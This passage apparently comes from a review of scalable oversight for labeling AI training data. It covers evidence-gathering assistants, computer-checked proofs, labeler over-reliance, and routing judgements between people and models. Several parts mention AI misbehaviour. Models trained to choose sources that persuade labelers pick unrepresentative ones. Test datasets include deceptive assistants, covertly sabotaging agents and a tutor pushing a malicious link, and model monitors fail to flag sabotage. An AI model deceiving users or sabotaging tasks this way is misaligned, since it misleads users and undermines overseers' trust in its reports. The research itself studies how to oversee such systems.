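The two statements are compatible. OpenAI may have carried out its announced plan without publishing the results, since companies rarely describe their labeling in detail. Bodkin and colleagues made their remark in a review of earlier research and did not survey the labs. The CriticGPT experiments used contractors and data from ChatGPT's training, but they were still experiments. Trębacz and colleagues later described CriticGPT as unsuitable for deployment because it was designed for simpler tasks, but they were discussing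 code review and did not say whether labelers had ever used it.

Trębacz defines scalable oversight as making people's ability to verify code grow as quickly as AI's ability to produce it, and presents the Codex reviewer as a practical example. By that definition, OpenAI has documented the use of scalable oversight in production since 2025. But the documented use is for checking code before it enters a product or an experiment, and OpenAI hasn't published a comparison of models trained on labels made with and without a critic's help.

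## Models that gather evidence for labelers

A model can gather evidence about an output, such as search results, quotations from web pages or the result of a test, and leave the judgment to the labeler. The labeler can inspect this evidence without trusting the model's conclusion or even knowing it, whereas a critique gives the labeler the model's opinion of the output.

A critique of the function that should open only files in "/safedir" might claim that the path check is insecure. A test run in which the function opened a file in "/safedir2" would be evidence for that claim. The labeler doesn't need to follow an argument about paths to see that this shouldn't have happened, and it doesn't matter whether the model that proposed the test understood the problem. Showing that the function is safe is harder, because even a hundred successful tests leave out the cases that nobody thought to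 try.

The evidence also has to be genuine. Language models can invent quotations and test results, so developers have ordinary software copy the quotation or run the test. The labeler then has to trust that software instead of the model, though the model still chooses which evidence the labeler sees.

### Answers with quotations

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a text-only web browser and trained it to answer questions using passages it copied from web pages. The labelers who compared its answers saw these passages, so they didn't have to research each answer themselves. Nakano and colleagues argued that this would make labels more accurate and consistent, because it is much easier to judge whether sources support a claim than whether the claim is true.

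DeepMind's GopherCite attached a quotation to each answer. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) restricted the model's output so that every quotation matched its source word for word. Labelers judged whether the answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to show that the whole answer was true. On one set of factual questions, the best version of GopherCite passed both tests 80% of the time.

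An answer with a supporting quotation can still be false. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, labelers rated 59.3% of GopherCite's answers as plausible and supported, but only 22.2% were both true and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the model answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. The labelers' comments suggest that they knew such answers weren't literally true. Menick and colleagues point out that the true answer was harder to support, because it is hard to find a page stating that Red Bull does not make people grow wings. Training on these labels would therefore favour claims that somebody has written down.

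### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a model can supply evidence that leaves people very little to judge. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was found with Anthropic's model Claude. It is 17 million lines long, too long for anyone to read, but the people who maintain Lean and its main library certified it the next day.

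*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how programs checked Alpöge's proof. Experts had already carefully vetted a statement of the hypothesis in the Mathlib library. Two programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly this statement, and several independent checking programs accepted the proof. People had to decide only whether the statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis.

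*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that all 175,187 of the proof's files passed a separate set of checks, which people could rely on without understanding the proof. Rubinstein's guide for human readers, a 265-page draft from the same week, still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove.

Checking that a Lean statement means what it appears to mean can be hard. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a line of Lean that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake is fairly harmless, since nobody could prove the statement. A bigger problem is a statement that is true but weaker than the reader assumes. OpenAI published 290 mathematics papers with Lean code in October 2026, and in about 38 of them the code didn't state the paper's main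 theorem, although OpenAI had never claimed that it did. Some statements are also very long. A recent Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions that someone would have to check.

People must also trust the checking program. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a series of bugs that AI models helped find in such programs during 2026. In response, Breitner wrote a checker that comes with a proof of its own correctness, and the community used it to check the Riemann proof.

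Most labeling tasks have no automatic checker like Lean. For example, someone still has to read and interpret a web page to find out whether it supports a sentence about nutrition.

### A fact-checking assistant

Jain and colleagues also tested how different kinds of help affect labelers who check whether sentences are accurate. Their 1,918 sentences came from answers that Gemini gave to users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority verdict became the reference label. Unaided labelers judged 75.1% of sentences correctly.

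The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained on fact-checks written by people. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they implied about each claim and gave a verdict on the whole sentence. In one example, it checked a sentence describing strawberries as a good source of vitamin C. It quoted one page stating that adults need 40 mg a day and another stating that 100 grams of strawberries contain 58.8 mg, and concluded that the sentence was accurate. A program checked that each quotation appeared word for word in the search results.

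The model's confidence, measured as the share of its repeated runs that agreed with the majority verdict, matched its accuracy fairly well. This confidence score could therefore be used to identify the sentences on which people might do better.

### Where the gains came from

The model's verdicts matched the reference labels on 87.7% of all sentences, while the majority verdicts of unaided labelers matched on 80.6%. An appendix gives 84.7% for the labelers, still below the model's figure. But the model did much worse on the 280 low-confidence sentences that Jain and colleagues routed to people.

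The model was right on about 1,682 sentences, including 169 of the 280 uncertain ones (60.5%), which leaves about 1,513 of the other 1,638 (92%). On the 280 uncertain sentences, the majority vote of unaided labelers was right 71.3% of the time, and the majority vote of labelers who saw evidence was right 84.5% of the time.

| Who judges the 280 uncertain sentences | Right on the 280 | Right on all 1,918 |
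|---|---|---|
| The model | 169 | 1,513 + 169 = 1,682 (87.7%) |
| Unaided labelers | 200 | 1,513 + 200 = 1,713 (89.3%) |
| Labelers who saw evidence | 237 | 1,513 + 237 = 1,750 (91.2%) |

The published figure for the last row is 91.3%, and the difference is due to rounding. Of the 168 sentences still labeled wrongly, 125 were ones the model was confident about and no person checked. Even if the labelers had made no mistakes on their 280 sentences, overall accuracy would have risen only to 93.5%.

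These gains are probably somewhat smaller than they look, for two reasons. First, the researchers chose the threshold of 0.62 because it worked well on these same sentences, although every threshold in a fairly wide range did better than the model alone. Second, the labelers in the last row included people who had taken part in earlier rounds, while those in the second row were new to the study. When practised labelers later judged the uncertain sentences without help, the total was 90.3%. Practice could therefore account for about half of the two-point gain from evidence, and possibly more, because the later result used fewer ratings per sentence.

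### Ten kinds of help

A separate experiment gives a fairer comparison because it ran all the conditions at about the same time, with different people in each. It had ten groups of about 72 people each, and everyone could search the web themselves. One group had no assistant. A second saw the assistant's search results, and a third saw those results plus the quotations it had selected, which the researchers call evidence. Six groups saw various combinations of its reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The last group saw two complete arguments, one that the sentence was accurate and one that it was inaccurate.

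On the 280 uncertain sentences, individual labelers were right 67.3% of the time without help and 73.3% with evidence. No other kind of help produced a statistically significant improvement. Labelers who saw only search results were right 68.7% of the time, so the assistant's selection of quotations seems to have mattered. Those who saw the two opposing arguments had the lowest accuracy, 64.9%, though this wasn't significantly different from having no help.

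The evidence result isn't conclusive by itself. Its p-value is 0.023, meaning a difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time if evidence had no effect. But the researchers compared nine kinds of help with the same unaided group. If none of them had any effect, the chance that at least one would look this different would be up to about one in five.

Evidence didn't save time either. All nine kinds of help made labelers slower, and those who saw only search results took the longest.

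### Measuring over-reliance

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) explains that over-reliance usually means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. Counting how often people agree with wrong verdicts overstates the problem, because people make some of the same mistakes without help. In the fact-checking experiment, the unaided group was wrong on 38.5% of the uncertain sentences that the model got wrong. A simple count would treat many of these errors as over-reliance, even though this group never saw the model's verdicts.

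Jain and colleagues therefore measured how much less accurate people were with help than without it on the sentences that the model got wrong. They also measured under-reliance, which is how often people were still wrong when the model was right. The table shows accuracy on the 280 uncertain sentences.

| Help | Model right | Model wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
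| Evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The paper's text doesn't give the 45%, but the other figures imply it. Since the model was right on 60.5% of these sentences,

0.605 × 86 + 0.395 × x = 69.8

and x is about 45.

Evidence raised people's accuracy by 8 points when the model was right and did not detectably lower it when the model was wrong. Adding the model's reasoning and verdicts nearly doubled the gain when the model was right, but lowered accuracy by about 16 points when it was wrong. The gain and loss mostly cancelled out, so a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would see a small improvement and miss that people were relying too much on the model.

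Evidence did no harm, probably because a model can find good sources and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. A labeler who sees only the sources can still draw the right one. The researchers sorted sentences by whether the model's final verdict was correct, not by whether its quotations were sound, so the experiment couldn't test this explanation directly or show how labelers would do with misleading quotations.

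If the percentages in the table held for other sentences, showing labelers the model's verdicts would be the best choice in only a narrow range of model accuracy. Showing reasoning and verdicts would give more accurate labels than showing evidence alone once the model was right more than about 74% of the time, but above about 76% the model would be more accurate than the labelers it was helping. This fits the researchers' data, in which some other kinds of help did better than evidence where the model was more confident, but the model did better still without people.

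Warnings and bonuses didn't stop labelers from relying too much on the model. The instructions told labelers that the assistant made mistakes, and each screen repeated the warning. In another test, labelers could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their labels right. The bonus raised unaided labelers' accuracy on the sentences that the model got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%. With the same bonus, labelers who saw the model's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse on those sentences than unaided labelers.

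### Practised labelers

In a later round, evidence no longer helped. Jain and colleagues had recruited from the same pool, and by then many of the labelers had practised on this task or similar ones. Without help, individual labelers were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the 280 uncertain sentences, they were right 74.1% of the time, about as often as less practised labelers had been with evidence.

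Evidence no longer made a significant difference to these labelers' accuracy. Seeing the model's full output, including its verdicts and confidence, lowered their accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. When the researchers combined the labelers' majority verdicts with the model's confident ones, overall accuracy was 90.3% if the labelers had no help, 90.5% if they saw evidence and 88.9% if they saw the full output.

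Practised labelers may have learned to find the same pages themselves, in which case the assistant's quotations would add little. Its verdicts could still mislead them, since the model was right on only 60.5% of these sentences. But the estimated effect of the evidence is imprecise, and the benefit could be as large as the earlier one.

An assistant that helps new labelers may not keep helping them. To check, developers could regularly have labelers work on a random sample of items without the assistant and compare their accuracy with and without it. This would require reliable reference labels, which Jain and colleagues expect to become harder to collect as models improve.

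### Convincing explanations

An earlier experiment with a weaker model also found that explanations cause more over-reliance than sources do. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Different groups received no help, ten Wikipedia passages, an explanation that ChatGPT had written from those passages, or some combination.

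Passages and explanations seemed to improve accuracy about equally overall. People were right 59% of the time without help, 73% with passages and 74% with an explanation. They took 1 minute per claim with an explanation and 2.5 minutes with passages. Accuracy with the two kinds of help differed when the claims were split by whether ChatGPT's explanation reached the right answer.

| Help | Explanation right | Explanation wrong |
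|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People who read a wrong explanation did worse than chance. Many found the explanations convincing because they included quotations from the passages, even when the quotations or the reasoning were wrong. Quotations therefore protect readers from error less well inside an argument than on their own. People who rejected a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself. One explanation called a claim about a judge's death and burial false, then gave facts that showed it was true.

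Showing people explanations for and against a claim reduced their over-reliance on ChatGPT, but was less useful than showing a single explanation when that explanation was right. ChatGPT could also write good arguments for false claims. For example, one false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in all-time wins. He ranked fifth, but ChatGPT's explanation supporting the claim repeated the false ranking as fact.

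Adding a wrong explanation to the passages also seemed to lower people's accuracy, from 54% to 43%. With only 16 people in each group, this could be chance, but it is consistent with the larger experiment by Jain and colleagues. Raw search results helped a lot in the experiment by Si and colleagues but hardly at all in the one by Jain and colleagues, probably because the unaided participants in the first were mostly guessing, while the Google DeepMind labelers in the second could search for themselves.

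A more recent experiment tested the effect of adding an explanation to a model's verdict. Warren and colleagues showed 208 people a model's verdicts on claims, with two source documents they could open with a click. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the model's uncertainty. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that summarises the results, the explanations did not increase over-reliance. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier findings, because everyone saw the model's verdict, so the experiment couldn't show whether people would have done better with the documents alone.

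The experiment suggests that people use evidence when it is easy to reach. Participants rated the documents as the most useful information whether or not they also had an explanation, and often used them to spot explanations that were persuasive but misleading. But they opened the documents less often when they had an explanation. In an earlier study that Warren and colleagues cite, the sources were links to other websites, and people clicked on any of them only 22–28% of the time. A labeling interface should probably show the relevant quotation on the same screen as the item.

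### When the evidence is selective

As with critiques, labelers can't easily tell what the model left out. Menick and colleagues note, for example, that an answer citing a scientific study may convince someone who doesn't know that several other studies failed to replicate the result.

Training can worsen a model's choice of sources. Nakano and colleagues warned that their procedure rewarded a model for choosing sources labelers would find convincing, even if they didn't represent the evidence fairly. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT, which tended to accept the assumptions in a question. When asked whether someone who dreams of doing something and makes a wish will succeed, it answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

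The fact-checking assistant's developers trained it on careful human fact-checks and told it to look for contradicting information as well as support. They didn't train it to win the approval of the labelers it helped. Its evidence did no harm when its verdict was wrong, but that finding may not hold for a generator that gathers evidence for its own answers and is rewarded when labelers accept them.

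The experiment also covered only one model and one task, and single sentences are unusually easy to check against quotations. One web page can be enough to confirm or refute a sentence about vitamin C. A long answer can mislead by omitting an important fact even if every sentence is accurate, and a labeler who checked a quotation for each sentence would find nothing wrong. Some claims also can't be supported by a short quotation. For example, to confirm that no US president was ever an AI researcher, a labeler would need the occupations of all the presidents.

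A second model could look for evidence against the first model's answer, as both Nakano and colleagues and Menick and colleagues suggested. The ten-group experiment tested a simple version of this by showing labelers two opposing arguments, which neither misled nor helped them. But Jain and colleagues hadn't trained the model to argue for both sides, and many labelers may have ignored the arguments because they had to read twice as much text as in any other condition.

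## Dividing judgements between people and models

In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, routing achieved complementarity, which means that people and the model together labeled more accurately than either did alone. Two studies in 2026 tried to achieve it on a wider range of tasks. In both, people were right about some of the items that the model got wrong, but the researchers found no reliable way to tell which ones.

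### Opportunity and risk

Shi and colleagues measure what people could add to a model by sorting items according to who gets them right. The opportunity is the share of items that the person gets right and the model gets wrong. The risk is the share that the person gets wrong and the model gets right. If a developer replaces some of the model's answers with the person's, the accuracy of the result is

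model accuracy + opportunity items replaced − risk items replaced

with both counted as shares of all items. A perfect router would replace the model's answer on every opportunity item and on no risk item, so

accuracy of a perfect router = model accuracy + opportunity

This also equals the person's accuracy plus the risk, so the gain over the more accurate of the two is the smaller of the opportunity and the risk.

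A less accurate person can be a better partner for a model than a more accurate one. Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 items. One person is right on 75 but misses all 20 of the items the model misses, so no router can do better than the model alone. Another person is right on only 60, but these include 15 of the model's 20 errors. A perfect router would send those 15 items to the second person and the rest to the model, and 95 judgements would be right.

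### What people and models got right

Shi and colleagues applied these measures to 3,957 items from eight datasets. Some items were questions about whether an AI assistant had behaved deceptively, whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, or which of two replies a user had preferred. Others tested factual knowledge, cultural knowledge, reasoning or judgements about bias. 416 people took part, and for each item, the most common answer among three of them counted as the human answer.

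People were right on 62.5% of the items and the model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 65.3%. Only people were right on 12.7% of the items (the opportunity), and only the model was right on 15.5% (the risk). A perfect router would have been right on 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0% of the items.

If people and Sonnet had made their errors independently, the opportunity would have been about 21.7% (people's accuracy of 0.625 times Sonnet's error rate of 0.347). The actual opportunity was 9 points lower because people and Sonnet tended to fail on the same items. A second model would still have added less than people did. On the items set aside for testing, the correlation between Sonnet's errors and Gemini 3 Flash's was 0.60, compared with 0.41 between people and models. A perfect router between the two models would have reached 74.9% accuracy, compared with 78.1–79.1% for one between people and either model.

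Some disagreements had a clear pattern. On one group of household tasks, people rightly refused 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet rightly refused only two that people accepted. Sonnet also mistook 31 honest reports by a simulated stock-trading agent for deceptive ones when people judged them correctly, and people made the same mistake on two reports that Sonnet judged correctly.

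The 78.0% is a generous upper limit for two reasons. First, Shi and colleagues chose tasks that were hard for models and rejected several safety benchmarks on which a model was already right about 96% of the time. Second, a perfect router's score includes lucky guesses. Someone who answered yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin would be right on half of Sonnet's errors, an opportunity of about 17%, but no real router could predict which half.

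Luck probably accounts for much of the possible gain from routing on the items that compared two replies, which made up a fifth of the total. People chose the reply that the user had preferred 46% of the time and Sonnet 53%, both close to chance, yet a perfect router would have scored 70%.

### Why routers gained so little

Shi and colleagues tested three routing rules. The first used whichever answer had the higher confidence. The second asked people whenever the model's confidence was below a threshold. The third used both confidence scores to predict which answer was right. They tried these rules on 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, model and type of human help. Even when they chose the rule that had done best on the test items for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better single source.

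Routing looks slightly better when all the datasets are pooled. Sonnet alone was right on 67.0% of the test items, and the best router between Sonnet and unaided people was right on 68.0%. Routing would have improved accuracy by one percentage point for a developer who otherwise used Sonnet for everything, but would usually not have helped one who already knew whether people or the model did better on each task.

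*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found a similarly small effect. The questions came from nine sources, including factual searches, long stories, graduate-level science and conversations with deceptive assistants. On 952 test items, people were right 49.9% of the time and GPT-5-mini 68.9%. Routing raised accuracy to 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points, or about four items. The researchers estimate that their experiment had only a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of items, so routing also had less room to improve accuracy than in the study by Shi and colleagues.

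Both teams adjusted the models' confidence scores to make them better calibrated. A score is well calibrated if, for example, answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. But routing also requires a score that tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, a property called discrimination. Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 items and gives every answer a confidence of 80%. The score is perfectly calibrated, but it can't help decide which items to send to people. Suppose another model with the same accuracy gives 80 answers a confidence of 95% and the other 20 a confidence of 20%. This score is also perfectly calibrated, but the 20 uncertain items contain 16 of the model's 20 errors. If people are right on 12 of those 20 items, sending the items to them raises accuracy from 80% to 88%.

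Discrimination is how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 50%. Sonnet's stated confidence gave 73% and Gemini's 68%, while the level of agreement among the three people gave 64%. The usual corrections for calibration don't improve discrimination, because they change the scores without changing the order of the items.

The model's confidence was worst at separating right judgements from wrong ones on some of the tasks where oversight matters most. Xu and colleagues tried 39 ways of computing GPT-5-mini's confidence on three datasets about deception, and all of them scored close to 50% on this measure. On transcripts of agents that might be secretly sabotaging a task, the model was wrong about 40% of the time, but its confidence stayed high.

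Shi and colleagues found the same problem with Sonnet. On unsafe household tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times in 39 cases where people were right. A router that measures confidence by agreement between repeated answers will never send such items to people.

Two models with similar accuracy can need different amounts of human work. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that audit patients' medical records, with people reviewing the uncertain cases. Two of the agents were right 72.8% and 72.5% of the time on their own. To reach 76%, the first needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the second 29.6%. The study was about using agents in a business, but a developer choosing a model to label data could run the same test.

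A model's low confidence isn't always a reason to ask a person, because some items are hard for everyone. Shi and colleagues looked at items on which at most three of Sonnet's five answers agreed. When people and Sonnet disagreed about these items, people were right more often on questions about culture (33 to 17), but Sonnet was right more often on reasoning puzzles (17 to 11).

Another approach is to route questions by their content. Xu and colleagues had noticed that people were better at recognising social manipulation and at finding facts that take a single search, while the model was better at spotting sabotage hidden in routine operations. Shi and colleagues wrote these patterns into instructions for GPT-5.4-mini, which decided whether a person or a model should answer each question. On average across the eight datasets, this routing scored about a point lower than the model alone,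 a difference that could be due to chance. Compared with the model alone, it gained about 5 points on one deception dataset but lost 7 on cultural knowledge.

Useful patterns may also reflect a quirk of one dataset. The questions about culture allowed several answers to be true. When Sonnet marked more than one as true and people disagreed with it, people were right 96 times and Sonnet 23 times. Using the human answer in those cases would have raised Sonnet's accuracy on this dataset by about 6 points. But the rule works because 93% of the questions have exactly one true answer, and a developer who knew this could tell the model instead.

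### Showing people several candidate answers

Since a verdict tends to anchor labelers, both teams tried showing them alternatives. Shi and colleagues showed people up to three answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short reason and no confidence score. They hoped this would help people notice when Sonnet's first choice was wrong.

People's overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, but their accuracy on the items that Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of all items, so the opportunity, meaning the share of all items that people got right and Sonnet got wrong, shrank from 12.7% (0.347 × 36.7%) to 7.1% (0.347 × 20.6%). The table breaks down the answers, and the figures for assisted people are calculated from the published accuracies.

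| Share of all items | Without help | With candidate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 49.8% | 54.6% |
| Only people right (opportunity) | 12.7% | 7.1% |
| Only Sonnet right (risk) | 15.5% | 10.7% |
| Both wrong | 22.0% | 27.6% |
| People's accuracy | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Accuracy of a perfect router | 78.0% | 72.4% |

The candidates barely changed people's accuracy, but they made people's judgements more like the model's and lowered the best result that any router could achieve by more than 5 points. A developer who measured only people's accuracy would miss both effects.

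In one item, a user asked an assistant which statement about eating disorders matched their demographic group. The assistant answered "statistically less likely", which assumes the user is male. When the user asked about this, the assistant replied that it had no information about their gender. The correct label is "deceptive", and all three unaided people chose it. The candidates included both labels, with a reason for each, but two of the three people who saw them chose "not deceptive".

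When Sonnet preferred a wrong answer and another candidate was right, people who picked one of the candidates chose the right one only 11% of the time on that deception dataset and 16% of the time on the items about two replies. They couldn't see which answer Sonnet preferred, so the reasons themselves may have persuaded them.

Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational. They ran the conditions as separate studies and have no record of assigning people to them at random. Some groups were also small. Only 11 people judged the household tasks without help, so a few unusually careful ones could have affected the results.

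The candidates also came from a version of Sonnet that couldn't search the web, while the version whose accuracy the researchers measured could search on some tasks. This probably explains why people's accuracy fell by 26 points on one set of 300 factual questions. It can't explain much of the overall loss of corrections, because people had corrected Sonnet on only about 30 of those questions, and roughly 220 corrections were lost across all the datasets. The lost corrections weren't all lucky guesses either, since people judging detailed plans for unsafe household tasks were right 89.7% of the time without help and 81.2% with it.

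Small mistakes in handling the data can distort the apparent effect of help. Shi and colleagues found that their unaided group for the factual questions mistakenly included older ratings, so it had about seven votes per question while the other groups had three. Combining more votes gives more accurate answers, so help looked worse than it was. On the questions about culture, their software had discarded 26% of the unaided answers because of formatting but almost none from one of the assisted groups, which made that kind of help look better than it was.

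Xu and colleagues got a more encouraging result by showing people two candidates only for items on which GPT-5-mini was uncertain. On 122 such items, the accuracy of individual people rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. Majority-vote accuracy rose less, from 35.2% to 38.5%.

Most of the gain came from people passing on the model's correct suggestions. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on the 46 items that the model got right and by 5.3 points, which could be chance, on the 76 that it got wrong. Weighted by the number of items, about two-thirds of the improvement came from items on which a developer could have used the model's answer without a human labeler.

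In this experiment, the candidates didn't lower people's accuracy on items the model got wrong, perhaps because unaided people were right on only 19% of those items. The larger study, by contrast, included many items on which the model was wrong and people would have been right.

Routing doesn't undo this loss of accuracy. A router already takes the model's answer on most of the items that the model gets right, so people's improvement on those items adds little. People are needed for the items that the model gets wrong, and the candidates made them less accurate on those. When Shi and colleagues combined assisted people with a router, most of the benefit of assistance disappeared, but accuracy on the model's errors was still 7 points lower than with unaided people.

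### Delegating parts of a question

A model can divide a question into subtasks and send people only the ones where its confidence is low, instead of showing them whole answers. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini do this and then combine its answers with people's into a final one.

On questions that required several facts, this method was right on 55% of the uncertain items, compared with 45% for unaided people and 30% for the model. Delegation is meant to work this way, since people could look up each missing fact separately. Accuracy on questions about long stories also rose, from 37.5% to 62.5%, but people answered almost none of those subtasks, and the model alone had the same 62.5% accuracy.

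Delegation failed on graduate-level science, where it got one of 12 questions right, while unaided people got six. It also got all 17 items about deception wrong. In one, an AI tutor was trying to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model divided the item into ten subtasks on topics such as weeds and ground cover, and none covered whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. These samples are small, but the subtasks make clear why delegation failed on deception.

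Shi and colleagues prevented the collapse by requiring the model to state the overall question and explain why each subtask mattered to it. On the transcripts of possible sabotage, people's accuracy rose from about 61% to 72%. Gemini, which wrote the subtasks, was also about 72% accurate, so people may mostly have been following it. Across all eight datasets, delegation raised people's accuracy from 62.5% to 64.5%, but on the items that Gemini got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The earlier figures on pre-filled subtasks suggest that people had few blanks to fill in.

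Dividing a question can also create new errors. One item asked for a Danish film director born exactly 24 years after a particular Danish singer and 60 years after a particular Danish film producer. Gemini had found the correct answer, Nicolas Winding Refn, but the interface showed the three labelers only the subtasks. The pre-filled subtasks gave each labeler a different starting point, and each arrived at a different wrong director.

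### Evidence from other kinds of work

Research on other kinds of work suggests that these results are normal. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In nearly all of them, a person made the final decision after seeing an AI system's output. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

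The result depended on who was better to begin with. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same interface and equally accurate AI for three different tasks, including these two:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
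|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, this kind of help will work less well as models become better than labelers at the task. Showing people explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

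Most of these experiments used older AI systems. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss disappears when the analysis includes only the studies from 2022 and 2023. But the loss reappeared in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an analysis of experiments with generative AI. It used AI agents to find and read the studies, and drew 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, the combination scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

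Combinations of people and AI did better in experiments where each handled different parts of the work. This supports dividing judgements between them instead of having people review the model's judgements. The experiments also differed in other ways, however, and the researchers checked only about 30 papers by hand at each stage of the analysis, so the result justifies testing such designs but doesn't yet prove that they work.

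### Why the fact-checking result did not carry over

Jain and colleagues credit their success to two conditions. The model's confidence matched its accuracy fairly well, and on items where the model was uncertain, people's accuracy fell less than the model's, so people did better than the model on those items.

The second condition did not hold in the study by Xu and colleagues. On the items where GPT-5-mini was least confident, the majority vote of unaided people was right 35.2% of the time and the model 37.7%, so sending all these items to people would have made the labels slightly less accurate. The first condition did not hold on deception, where confidence was almost no help in identifying wrong answers.

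The success did carry over to some similar tasks. Xu and colleagues included 180 test questions that people could answer by searching the web. Routing raised accuracy on these from 86.7% to 88.3%. This 1.6-point gain matched the one in the original experiment, but it amounted to only three questions. On a similar set of 240 questions, Shi and colleagues' best router improved on Sonnet by 5 points, from 81.2% to 86.2%. It barely improved on Gemini, which was already right on 89.2%.

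People can find the answer to a factual question that a model got wrong if they search in a different place or read a page more carefully, so their answers are partly independent of the model's. A labeler without special training will usually fail on a logic puzzle or chemistry question that the model can't solve. Both later studies recruited people from an online pool, and experts might have corrected more of the models' errors on difficult subjects.

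Differences in method also favoured the original experiment. Jain and colleagues chose their confidence threshold using the same sentences on which they reported the result, while both later teams chose theirs using separate items. The original experiment also had only one task, so it needed only one threshold. Shi and colleagues used the same threshold for very different tasks, although 80% confidence may not mean the same thing for a question about culture as for a transcript of possible sabotage.

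The later studies didn't test whether evidence without a verdict helps labelers, so they don't contradict the finding that it does. Candidate answers and pre-filled subtasks both show people the model's conclusions, which had caused over-reliance in the fact-checking experiment too. Shi and colleagues recommend next testing whether showing evidence helps, particularly on items where the model is confident and wrong.

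### Routing comparisons for reward models

Developers can also use routing to save money on the comparisons that train a reward model. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this without relying on a model's stated confidence. A language model first labels every comparison, and the developers train a reward model on these labels. For each pair, they then subtract the reward model's score for the losing response from its score for the winning one.

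If the difference is large and positive, the label fits the pattern that the reward model has learned from the other labels. A difference near or below zero suggests a mistake. For example, if the language model preferred answer A but the reward model scores A at 0.3 and B at 0.8, the difference is −0.5 and the label is suspect. The method automatically reverses the labels with the most negative differences and sends the next group to people. The developers then train a new reward model on the corrected labels and those that seem reliable, and repeat the process.

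On two public preference datasets, this matched the quality of full human labeling with 6–7% of the human work. But the experiment counted the human labels as correct by definition. The risk described above was therefore zero, and routing an item to a person could never make its label worse. People alone would have scored 100%, and no combination could have beaten them. The result shows that routing can reproduce human labels with much less human work, but not whether it can produce labels more accurate than people's.

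Models trained on the routed labels did better than models trained on all-human labels. This may be because the method removed some inconsistent human labels, but the comparison doesn't establish that.

The method is weakest against systematic errors. If the language model usually prefers longer answers, the reward model will learn the same preference, and the biased labels will look reliable. As a safeguard, people check a sample of the labels that look reliable, but this sample is less than 0.1% of the data, or fewer than 100 labels for 100,000 comparisons. It would reveal a model that had badly misunderstood the task, but probably not a bias that affected 3% of its labels.

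Routing also affects whose preferences a model learns. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) considers groups of users who want different things from a model. Its method uses a limited number of human labels for selected comparisons and AI labels for the rest. The choice of comparisons determines how accurately the training data represent each group, so the method evaluates a selection by its effect on the welfare of all the groups. A router designed only for average accuracy could leave a small group's preferences to an AI labeler that predicts them badly.

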